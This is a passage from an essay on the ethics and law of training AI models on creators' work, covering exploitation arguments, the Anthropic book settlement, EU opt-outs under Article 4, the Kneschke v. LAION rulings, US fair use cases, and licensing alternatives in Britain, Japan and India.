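His point about lost readers is too strong where a site can use Google's newer controls, which let it refuse without leaving the ordinary search results. But his point about substitutes holds whatever controls Google offers, because even a publisher that loses nothing by refusing gains little bargaining power if Google can get much the same news from somebody else.

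Competition authorities have so far done more about the penalties for refusing than about how much creators are paid for agreeing. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold pages from AI features in search and from its other AI services, including for training, and not to treat them worse in ordinary results for doing so. Google has nine months to comply. It doesn't have to remove pages from models already trained on them, and it may still use open-source datasets that contain them.

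Some respondents to the CMA's consultation doubted that publishers could realistically use these controls, because AI Overviews are so prominent and people increasingly rely on them. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued for mandatory licensing instead. They pointed to the EU, where publishers had gained a right to refuse or demand a fee, but Google's greater bargaining power had undermined it. The CMA still expects its order to reduce the imbalance. It says it will do further work, if needed, to ensure "a fair exchange of value", so it has not yet decided what publishers should be paid.

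France has gone further, though against a different company. Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, reports that in July the competition authority required Meta to draw up a payment plan and resume talks with traditional media. In August, French publishers asked the authority to impose the same requirements on Google over AI Overviews.

The European Commission is still collecting evidence and has asked publishers whether they plan to use Google's opt-out and what commercial factors affect their decision (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Five French publisher groups have since added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). In its decision against Google's search business earlier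 in the year, the Commission made no finding on AI Overviews (Rijo, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

This evidence mainly concerns large publishers and answers in search. It supports a charge of exploitation better on Vrousalis's account than on Wertheimer's, because the authorities have documented Google's power over publishers but have not worked out a fair price.

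### One work in a million

Most creators have a different problem from the news publishers. Refusing costs them little, but it costs the developer even less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a model on a million works and the model is worth $100 million. Each extra work adds less value than the one before it. Once the collection is large, each tenfold increase in its size adds about $16.7 million to the model's value.

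| Works removed | Fall in the model's value |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7 |
| 500,000 | $5 million |
| 900,000 | $16.7 million |
| 990,000 | $33.3 million |
| All 1,000,000 | $100 million |

A developer who already has the other 999,999 works will pay at most $7 for the fox. If it splits that gain evenly with the illustrator, she gets $3.50. If drawing up a contract costs $10, the developer won't make an offer. Every other creator is in the same position, so a million creators bargaining separately would get at most about $7 million in total for a collection the developer can't do without. In a collection of ten million works, one work would be worth about 72 cents, and the price falls towards zero as the collection grows.

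If all the creators bargained together and the developer had no substitutes, they could threaten to take away the whole $100 million. An even split would then give them $50 each, even though the fox drawing is the same in both cases.

The creators didn't produce the $100 million on their own. The model would also be worth nothing without its engineers or its chips, so the engineers and chip suppliers could make the same threat. Real works also differ in value. A newspaper's archive may be hard to replace, which helps explain why developers sign contracts with newspapers but rarely with individual illustrators.

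Neoclassical economists, including Joan Robinson, held that an employer exploits a worker by paying her less than her marginal product, the amount that her work adds. By that standard, $7 is enough for the fox. But people hired early add more than people hired late, even if they do identical work, so this standard can require unequal pay for the same job. Paying everyone the average product avoids that problem. The average here is $100 per work before anyone else takes a share, but equal shares would ignore real differences between works.

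Wertheimer's test helps creators less than it first appears to. In a competitive market with a million similar pictures for sale, the price would be close to $7, and a developer who paid that might not be exploiting anybody. But the actual market has few large buyers, many sellers didn't know they had anything to sell, and the usual price has been zero.

These numbers also make Google's complaint about free riders look odd. One publisher's refusal to allow training hardly weakens Gemini. If it is still unfair for that publisher to benefit from the traffic without contributing, it seems equally unfair for Google to benefit from a million small contributions without paying for them.

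### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much it helps creators to act together. In June 2025 a federal court in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not. The company settled for $1.5 billion and had to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026 (Mills 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*).

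The settlement covered about 482,000 books, which comes to roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. That is far more than any single author could have got by threatening to withhold one book from a model. The authors and publishers were suing as a class, and they could threaten to seek damages that don't depend on how useful a book is for training. American law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work.

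So the $3,100 per work settled a piracy claim. Anthropic had also bought printed books and scanned them for training, and the same court held that this was fair use, so Anthropic owed those authors nothing beyond the sale of the book. Mills reports that later court filings already cite the amount per work as a benchmark for damages, but it is a poor benchmark for the fair price of a training licence.

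Not everyone whose book was in the pirated collections got paid. The settlement left out books that weren't registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and it paid nothing for the gardening blog or the fox.

### Who gets the licensing money

Developers pay for some of their data. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, lists such deals in *AI Licensing* (2025) and presents them as signs of an expanding market. The money goes first to whoever holds the rights or controls access, and their contracts determine how much reaches the creator.

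When Reddit filed to go public in 2024, it valued its data licensing contracts at $203 million over two to three years. The people who wrote the posts received none of that money. Later that year, HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year training licence worth $5,000 a book, to be split equally between author and publisher. Authors could decline. The *Bartz* settlement also splits the payment for most trade books equally between author and publisher, unless they agree otherwise.

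A developer can therefore pay a fair price without the creator being treated fairly. If it pays Reddit a proper market rate, any complaint about the money is against Reddit. Reddit could answer that its users get a free forum in return for their posts. Many users may think that a fair exchange, but they agreed to it before anyone was offering hundreds of millions of dollars for what they wrote.

### Reasons to doubt the charge

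Free access to a chatbot isn't payment for the illustrator's drawings, though OpenAI's Jason Kwon has described free access as part of a trade. She may use a free chatbot to write her invoices, but people who have never published anything get the same access. And a benefit wouldn't rule out exploitation, just as the captain's anchor didn't.

The benefits do matter on Roemer's account, because he asks whether a group would be better off withdrawing. If creators as a whole would be worse off in a world where nobody had trained on their work, developers don't exploit them in his sense. That could easily be true of plumbers who write advice columns and false of illustrators, so the answer depends on how we group creators.

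A developer may also point out that any single work hardly matters. But a company that quietly kept one cent of change from each of a million customers would make $10,000, and it couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody missed a cent.

I think the strongest of these objections is that competition isn't exploitation. A company exploits someone only if it gains from her, so a developer that trained only on old paintings doesn't exploit the illustrator whose clients it takes. If a model did train on her work, the size of the exploitation is the difference between what the developer paid her and a fair price for the use, not the commissions she lost. In the invented example, that difference might be $7 or $50. An illustrator who used to earn $40,000 a year may well have a just claim to that money, but it won't replace her income.

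## Which default have courts and governments chosen, and why?

Suppose the illustrator puts her picture of a fox online and says nothing about AI. In Germany, a company may copy it to train an image generator, because a statute permits this until she objects. In Japan, the company may usually copy it even if she objects. In Britain, it needs a licence if it trains there for profit. In the United States, the answer depends on how judges apply fair use, and so far they disagree.

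Lawmakers and judges argue about whether AI developers need a creator's consent, and about how requiring it would affect creators and the AI industry. They have seldom defended any of these rules by claiming that the creator consented.

### The European exception

The European Union chose its default in its copyright directive of April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. In its opinion on generative AI, the European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, explains that the directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, one for scientific research and one for any other purpose. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to produce information such as patterns and correlations.

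Under the general exception in Article 4, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them, and may keep the copies as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the exception applies only if the rightholder has not expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner". For works on the open web, the directive's example is a machine-readable notice. Research organisations rely on Article 3 instead, and rightholders can't opt out of that exception, as heise online's *AI Training* notes of the German version.

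According to the directive's preamble, companies and public bodies were also mining data and couldn't be sure whether they needed permission. Legislators wrote Article 4 to give them legal certainty and encourage innovation, not because they assumed that authors who say nothing have agreed. A developer may copy the fox under Article 4 even if the illustrator has never heard of the rule, much as walkers may use a public footpath across a farm without the farmer's consent.

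The AI Act of 2024 built on this. Under Article 53(1)(c), companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must also use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. A company that fails to do so risks penalties, including the withdrawal of its model from the European market, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

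### A refusal in the wrong form

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found that much depends on whether an opt-out is valid. In late 2021 LAION, a non-profit that compiles open datasets, downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website and used software to check whether it matched its caption. LAION was building a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned pictures. The agency's website prohibited automated programs from scraping or downloading its contents, but it did so in ordinary English sentences.

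In September 2024, Hamburg's district court rejected Kneschke's suit under the research exception. It also suggested that the agency's sentences were probably a valid reservation, since language models can read ordinary prose. On 10 December 2025, the city's higher regional court dismissed his appeal and found that the sentences were not a valid reservation.

The appeal judges held that a reservation is machine-readable if software can interpret it, not merely load it, well enough to leave the work out automatically. They judged this by late-2021 technology, and Kneschke hadn't proved that tools that could reliably interpret a prose notice were widely available then. He argued that somebody could easily have written one, but Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* reports that the court rejected this because he raised it too late. The notice's wording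 also counted against him because it banned "scraping" and "caching" without naming text and data mining, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

Requiring opt-outs in a form that machines can act on is reasonable, because lawyers can't read each of the millions of sites a crawler visits, and developers need to know in advance what counts as a refusal. The judges' reasoning is weaker where they use the opt-out to apply the three-step test, which copyright exceptions must pass under international and EU law. The last step is that the exception must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. The court found no such prejudice partly because Kneschke could have opted out. But he had relied on the agency's notice, which told everyone, in words that any person at LAION could have understood, not to scrape the site, so in practice the option to refuse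 did not protect him.

The rules of proof add to the difficulty. A developer has to show that nobody made a reservation. If a reservation is found, the rightholder has to show that it was machine-readable on the day of the copying. An illustrator who sues in 2026 over a portfolio copied in 2021 therefore needs evidence of what text-reading software could do when the portfolio was copied.

An opt-out written in plain sentences may be more likely to succeed today. In Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller, an editor of the IETF's vocabulary for AI preferences, doubts that a court would decide the same way about copying done in 2025. Other European courts have already applied different standards, though not in cases about AI training. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice. A Danish court accepted a ban in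 a website's public data policy in October 2025, so almost any text on an open page might be enough. The law firm Garrigues warns that Article 4(3) can't work uniformly across the EU's single market if each country decides for itself what is appropriate.

Even a perfect notice wouldn't have helped Kneschke, because LAION also won under the research exception. LAION qualified as a research organisation even though commercial developers later used its dataset, some of its members worked for large technology companies, and it had accepted outside computing power. A non-profit may therefore compile a dataset over a rightholder's objection, and companies may then use the dataset to find the work. But a company that downloads the picture for its own commercial training still has to rely on Article 4, so a valid reservation should prevent the download.

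Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the case in September 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reported. It will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

In a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce, a Munich court limited what the exception permits when a rightsholder hasn't opted out. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the judges distinguished between assembling the data, training the model and using the finished model. They held that the exception doesn't cover lyrics that stay in the model in reproducible form, because keeping them there no longer serves data mining. Under this ruling, a developer may analyse songs if the songwriter hasn't opted out, but the exception doesn't let it keep reproducible lyrics in its model.

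### An opinion on a question nobody had to answer

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, received its first case on generative AI in 2025. The Hungarian publisher Like Company, which runs a news site about Lake Balaton, is suing Google over Gemini. One of its articles reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When someone asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a 25-metre pool that the article hadn't mentioned, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice about such answers and about training.

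In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, Maciej Szpunar advises the judges to declare the training questions inadmissible because they are hypothetical. Nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The publisher was also relying on a special right over the "online use" of press articles, and he doesn't consider training an online use.

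He answered them anyway for completeness, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. He reasoned that training involves copying, but that the mining exception generally permits it. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he set two limits. Developers need lawful access, so they may not use obvious pirate sites or bypass technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. He named robots.txt and Google-Extended as suitable means, and thought that a clause in a site's terms of service could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it.

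It is difficult to check whether a developer has respected a refusal. Szpunar points to the AI Act, which requires large providers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary may help a newspaper whose domain appears in it, but an illustrator is unlikely to learn from it whether a particular drawing was in the training data.

In the opinion, Szpunar argues from costs as well as from the text of the directive. Schrepel lists passages in which Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce income from licences. Szpunar also thinks that negotiating with each rightholder would involve considerable transaction costs, and that copyright doesn't protect anyone against competition as such. He accepts that creators lose something under the default, but doesn't think the kind or size of the loss makes the exception unlawful.

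Szpunar finds in the same opinion that developers may train on open pages and that leaving a page open isn't consent to a chatbot's use of it. These findings are consistent because the exception makes consent unnecessary until somebody objects. The opinion is the clearest statement by a European legal authority that the opt-out rule has to be defended without relying on tacit consent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had not ruled as of early December 2026. Its judges were only beginning their deliberations, according to the Court's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026). If the Court accepts the Advocate General's advice on admissibility, its judgment may not decide anything about training.

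### Fair use and the silent creator

American law has no text and data mining exception and no statutory opt-out. Judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The owner's refusal isn't one of them. In 1994 the Supreme Court considered a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", which the song's publisher had refused to license. The Court said that if a use is otherwise fair, nobody needs to ask for permission, so a refusal doesn't count against the user.

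A creator who objects is therefore in much the same position as one who says nothing. If training is fair use, a developer needs no licence from either. Otherwise it needs one from both, unless a court infers a licence from a creator's conduct, as in *Field*. Opt-outs exist in the United States because companies offer them.

Judges have so far disagreed mainly about market harm. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case behind the settlement over pirated books, Judge Alsup found training highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a new purpose, in this case building a system that writes new text. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. Alsup refused to count competition from new works as a harm. He also refused to count lost fees from licensing books for training, because he thought the Copyright Act didn't entitle authors to that market.

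Judge Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. He also thought training was transformative and ruled for the developer. But he considered market harm the most important factor, and thought a model could do serious harm by flooding the market with competing books. The thirteen authors lost because they had produced hardly any evidence of this. He stressed that his decision affected only those thirteen, and that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Developers had told him that having to license works would stop the technology, but he found this hard to believe, since companies that expect to earn enormous sums from their models could find a way to pay.

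Chhabria agreed with Alsup that lost training fees can't count as harm, because counting them would be circular. An author loses a fee only if developers had to pay it, and the court is deciding whether they had to.

A third judge, Stephanos Bibas, counted those fees in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross was building a legal search engine and asked for a licence to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, but Thomson Reuters refused to license a competitor. Ross then obtained training material that another company had prepared from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law in court opinions. In February 2025 Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross had used the headnotes to make a rival tool, and Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data even if Thomson Reuters had never sold any.

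| Case | Ruling on training | Market harm the judge was willing to count |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* (June 2025) | Fair use | None from new competing works or lost training fees |
| *Kadrey* (June 2025) | Fair use, on the evidence presented | A flood of competing works, but not lost training fees |
| *Ross* (February 2025) | Not fair use | A direct competitor, and lost sales of training data |

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling. This was the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The court also held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright to protect them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under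 which copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are hardly any other ways to express its idea. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the fair use analysis should worry companies sued over generative AI.

They have some reason to worry, since a court of appeals has now rejected the idea that training is always fair. But Ross's product pointed lawyers to court opinions rather than generating text, and it competed directly with the service whose material it had used. An image generator trained on the fox competes with the illustrator less directly, although it may take more of her work. The ruling also binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which does not include New York or California, where most of the generative AI cases are.

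### The government's argument and the New York case

The largest of those cases is the one against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Stein, who has yet to rule on fair use. At the start of September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI. It argued mainly that rules holding back the American AI industry would threaten national security and help foreign adversaries, and that the cost of licences would leave training to an oligopoly of the largest companies (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). A spokesman for The New York Times replied that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies, which simply need to pay fairly.

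National security is a reason to let companies train, but a poor reason to let them train without paying. A government that needs land for an airbase can take it from an unwilling farmer, but it compensates him. The department's point about oligopoly is a better answer to the newspaper because it concerns payment. That point depends on what licences would cost small developers, which we can't work out from principle. Both arguments apply equally whether or not a work's owner has refused. If the country's safety requires training on newspapers, it presumably requires training on those that block GPTBot too.

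On 6 November Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs, Hendrix reports. Creators appear on both sides. The screenwriters' guilds, the filmmaker Ken Burns and the writers' organisation PEN America support the plaintiffs, while Authors Alliance, the writer Kevin Kelly and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. support OpenAI and Microsoft.

In December 2025, Stein dismissed a claim that OpenAI's crawlers had violated another law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, by ignoring robots.txt files. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and IGN, had brought the claim under the Act's ban on bypassing technical measures, which Reddit also used against SerpApi. The ban covers only measures that effectively control access to a work. Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. Google's bot detection, the measure at issue in Reddit's claim,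 is closer to an access control because it tries to block bots.

Stein was surely right about the technology, but the same file can have a very different legal effect in Europe. If Ziff Davis published the same two lines on a server in Dublin, a developer who copied the pages there for commercial training would lose the protection of Article 4. The file's format is a convention among engineers, but a legislature determines its legal effect.

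### Judge Chin and the unclaimed books

American courts considered an opt-out scheme for copying on this scale long before generative AI. Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and authors and publishers sued the next year. By the time a federal judge in New York, Denny Chin, considered their proposed settlement, Google had scanned more than 12 million books. Under the settlement, Google could have sold access to whole out-of-print books and shared the revenue with the copyright owners, unless the owners told it not to.

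Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. He pointed out that the authors had sued over scanning and short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell entire books in the future. It would also have given Google a near-monopoly over books whose owners nobody could find, since no competitor could have got the same permission. He thought it went against the purpose of copyright to make owners come forward to protect their rights when Google had copied their books without asking. He suggested that changing the scheme from opt-out to opt-in would weaken many of the objections.

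Those owners would have been paid, unlike most creators who don't opt out of AI training. They also had formal notice and a deadline, so the scheme came closer than robots.txt does to meeting Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, but Chin still wouldn't treat their silence as permission.

In 2013, however, Chin decided that scanning the books for a search engine that showed only short extracts was fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Google therefore didn't need permission from any copyright owner to do this. The two rulings are consistent. An opt-out can't replace permission that the law requires, but a company that doesn't need permission can choose whether to offer an opt-out. Chin's 2011 judgment helps today's creators only if training turns out to be more like selling the books than indexing them.

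### Britain and Australia hesitate

British law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed adding one for commercial training, with an opt-out like the EU's, and requiring developers to disclose what they use. It hoped to give creators more control and developers more certainty.

The consultation drew about 11,500 responses. In a progress report a year later, the government said that 88% of those who used its online form wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 7% wanted to leave the law alone. Only 3% supported the government's own preference, an exception with an opt-out, and 0.5% supported an exception without one. In March 2026 the government said that it no longer had a preferred option.

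These figures show that the opt-out had few committed supporters, though they don't measure public opinion, since people chose whether to respond and creators' organisations had urged their members to do so. People who think permission is necessary consider the opt-out too weak, and developers who think permission is unnecessary have no reason to want it. A compromise can be sensible policy without being anyone's first choice, but the government had presented this one as something both sides would welcome.

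Britain's existing rule protects its creators less than it seems to, because copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. A company can avoid needing a British licence by training its model on rented computers in a country that doesn't require one. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, it dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

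Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, but a year later the government was considering an opt-out. The Creators' Rights Alliance, a group of 23 British organisations, objected on 22 October 2026. In *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026), it warns that an Australian opt-out could weaken protection around the world, because a developer could bring British novels and Canadian photographs to Australia and train on them there. It also argues that no individual could find and opt out every copy of their work, including those on social media, and asks for an opt-in rule.

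The EU tried to deal with this problem in the preamble to the AI Act, which says that any company placing a general-purpose model on the European market should comply with the Act's copyright policy duty wherever it trained the model, so that nobody gains an advantage from looser rules abroad. But a preamble guides interpretation and can't create a duty by itself. In the hypothetical part of his opinion, Szpunar considers whether European copyright law can apply to training outside Europe.

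### No veto, with or without payment

Japan went furthest in the developers' favour. Since 2019, article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let people use a work in any way they need to, provided their purpose isn't to enjoy, or let others enjoy, the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Data analysis is a listed example. The only general limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

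This rule rests on the theory that copyright protects the income authors earn from people who want to read, watch or listen to their work. On this theory, software that measures statistical patterns in a novel doesn't deprive the author of that income. The statute thus adopts the argument from non-expressive use. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 partly accepts the objection that generators can depend on creators' expression. The exception doesn't cover a company that trains a model in order to output the creative expression in particular works, because enjoyment is then one of the company's purposes. The agency also thinks that copying a database which its owner sells for data analysis could unreasonably prejudice the owner.

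Japan's rule depends on the developer's purpose rather than, as in the EU, on what the rightholder has written, so it usually makes no difference whether the illustrator opts out. She might have a claim, even without opting out, if a studio tuned a model on her foxes alone to generate more of them.

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and creators could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it as royalties. The proposal would pay even creators who say nothing, which no opt-out rule does by itself.

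The European Copyright Society similarly wants the European Commission to look for the best way to pay creators, including rights to remuneration. But its scholars are wary of relying on licences alone. Their *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns of a "licensing economy" run by multinational companies that would not solve the problems of creators' consent and the distribution of revenue.

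A Belgian law of 2022 entitles authors and performers to payment from streaming services and online platforms, even after they have signed over their other rights to a producer. They cannot waive or sell this entitlement. The law doesn't cover AI training, but it shows how a payment right can work. In a challenge to the law by subsidiaries of Google, Spotify and others, Advocate General Szpunar advised on 19 November 2026 that EU law in principle allows a country to separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it. But he found some of the detailed rules unlawful, and thought that rightholders must stay free to allow a use for nothing (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). People who want to give their work away might raise the same objection to a compulsory payment for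 training.

### Driving on the right, and deciding who pays

| Legal system | Creator who says nothing | Creator who refuses | Main reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commercial training allowed | Commercial training not allowed, if the refusal is machine-readable | Certainty for developers, with control for those who want it |
| United States | Depends on fair use | Depends on fair use | New purpose, weighed against market harm |
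| Japan | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | Analysis isn't enjoyment of the work |
| Britain | Commercial training needs a licence | Commercial training needs a licence | Copying is the owner's right, and the proposed change found little support |
| India (proposal) | Allowed, with payment | Allowed, with payment | Access for developers and income for creators |

Someone who thinks the default is a convention could cite this table as support. Countries also differ over which side of the road to drive on, and nobody thinks either choice wrongs drivers. Artists still draw in Japan and companies still build models in Europe, so more than one rule seems workable.

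Strong opposition to a change doesn't refute this view. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of Swedish voters rejected a switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, nearly as large a share as the 88% who asked the British government for licences in every case. Sweden switched anyway in 1967. But the Swedes who objected were mostly worried about the expense and danger of switching, whereas creators say the opt-out takes something from them and gives it to somebody else. Even defenders of the opt-out agree that it shifts gains from one group to another. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, supports the European opt-out but rejects the usual talk of "balance", arguing that every rule divides gains and losses between the AI sector and rightholders in a different proportion.

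Countries also have different incentives when they set rules for driving and for AI training. Once most of its neighbours drive on the right, a country has a reason to join them, and its neighbours gain nothing if it stays on the left. With training, however, a country may gain by being the exception. If Britain, France and Canada all required licences, Australia could attract data centres by not requiring them, and the others would lose business and some of the protection they had given their creators. Lewis's conventions hold because each party wants to match the rest, but here each government has some reason to undercut the others. The Justice Department's warning about foreign adversaries is one such reason.

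The differences between countries' rules don't prove that legislatures are answering a moral question either. They come partly from different guesses about the facts, such as how much investment an opt-in rule would drive away, and partly from which industries each country has. Two governments could agree completely on what creators are owed and still choose different rules because only one expects developers to leave.

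But guesses about investment don't explain why Chin thought owners shouldn't have to come forward, why Alsup and Chhabria disagree about whether a flood of machine-written novels wrongs novelists, or why Japan's rule depends on whether anyone enjoys the work. These are judgements about what creators may claim from others, and people can be mistaken about them, as Parliament was about the wages of married women. Disagreement between countries doesn't show that these questions have no right answer, just as disagreement about child labour in 1850 didn't.

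A legislature nevertheless has a better claim to choose the default than the companies that wrote it into their crawling policies. It can hear from people who have never edited a robots.txt file, and voters can replace it. Creators who lose such a vote may still think the result unjust, but they can't complain that nobody consulted them. Europe's default has less of this authority than its place in a statute suggests. When the EU adopted Article 4 in 2019, hardly any illustrator could have guessed that it would one day cover image generators. When the EU passed the AI Act, legislators already treated Article 4 as settled law.

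## What would asking first cost?

Many defenders of the opt-out rule argue that nobody could ask every creator and that a country which insisted on it would fall behind in AI, rather than claiming that creators agreed to anything. This argument persuades people who build models more than it persuades others. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey in which 31% of AI practitioners favoured being able to use copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4% of the public. This may be because practitioners know better how long it takes to look up licences and contact owners.

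A developer that asks first has to find owners, pay the fees they charge, and accept any loss in model quality when they refuse or never reply. It can reduce one of these burdens by accepting more of another. For example, if it can't find the owner of a photograph, it can stop searching, leave the photograph out and accept a slightly worse model. So when a developer calls asking impossible, it usually means that it couldn't ask everyone and still use everything.

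### Finding the owners

A Californian bill, AB 412, would have made developers document which registered works they had trained on, and it drew attention to how poor ownership records are. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the US Copyright Office offers no efficient way to identify works and connect them with their owners. Nobody can search its register automatically in bulk. Owners often register photographs and newspaper articles in groups, with little information about each item. Some pictures on Flickr may be registered while others aren't, and someone may post an original poem in a chat forum under a name that can't be traced to them. EFF's Joe Mullin (2026), in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible*, adds that a software company can register code without revealing it to the public. Copyright doesn't depend on registration, so even a perfect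 register would leave out most of the web.

Legislators changed the bill in June 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the new version, explains that owners would send their registration numbers to a developer, which would have 30 days to check its records for matching copies. Developers would no longer have to identify unknown owners. Opponents still objected to the penalties, which could reach $1,000 per day of delay. According to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, a Senate committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and it went no further.

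That amendment wouldn't work for an opt-in rule. A developer that only has to tell an owner what it has already used can wait for her to come forward, but one that needs her permission has to know who owns the fox before copying it. EFF's objections are therefore stronger against an opt-in rule than against the amended bill.

Some owners can't be found, and lawyers call their works orphan works. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites estimates that about 13% of the books still in copyright in the EU are orphans, as are up to 95% of newspapers from the early twentieth century. Clearing the rights to old material can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising it. Newer works can also be difficult. The number of songwriters and publishers behind each song has tripled in 60 years, and a developer may need an answer from all of them.

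An illustrator with a contact form on her website is much easier to find, but writing to her and drawing up a contract may still cost more than one drawing of a fox adds to a model's value.

The difficulty of finding rights holders doesn't explain everything developers did, though. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts court findings that Meta began negotiating with several book publishers, found licensing harder than it had expected, and turned to pirated copies. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog". Publishers are easy to contact, and the companies knew whom to ask, but pirated copies were quicker and free.

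### A veto or a payment

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect what somebody has. Under a property rule, nobody may take it without paying a price the owner accepts. A homeowner can turn down any offer for her house. Under a liability rule, somebody may take or damage it without the owner's agreement but must pay an amount set by a court or another authority. A driver who dents a parked car doesn't negotiate beforehand, but he owes the owner the cost of the repair.

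Calabresi and Melamed thought a liability rule could be better when bargaining is difficult. In one of their examples, a town wants a park on land that belongs to many people. Even if the park is worth more to the town than the land is to its owners, each owner may hold out for a larger share, and the sale may fail.

Biga similarly argues that if every piece of training data needs authorisation, too many people hold a veto and nobody can use the whole, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. The comparison with land only partly works, because one owner in the middle of a park can ruin it, while one illustrator who refuses hardly affects a model and so can't demand a high price. The main difficulty with an opt-in rule is the cost of asking so many people, most of whom can't block anything.

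The possible rules differ in how much they leave to the creator:

| Rule | Can she refuse? | What happens if she says nothing | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, one owner at a time | Yes | The developer leaves her work out | Find her and ask |
| Collective licence | Yes, by staying out or withdrawing | It depends on whether the licence covers non-members | Agree terms with an organisation |
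| Compulsory licence | No | The developer uses her work and pays a set fee | Pay a central body |
| Opt-out | Yes | The developer uses her work and pays nothing | Check for refusals |
| Exception without an opt-out | No | The developer uses her work and pays nothing | Nothing |

The opt-out rule is an odd case under Calabresi and Melamed's distinction between property rules and liability rules. It works like a property rule for a creator who knows how to refuse. A creator who says nothing gets neither a veto nor payment, which is less than she would get under a compulsory licence.

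Collective licensing has long let people use copyrighted works without asking each rights holder. A radio station, for example, pays a composers' society for the right to play its members' music instead of asking each composer. In the Nordic countries, the law lets some of these organisations also license the works of non-members, who can claim payment or withdraw. Norway's National Library has put books that are still in copyright online under such an agreement. This is also an opt-out system, but people who don't opt out can be paid. A legislature could therefore spare AI developers the work of finding each rights holder and still require them to pay.

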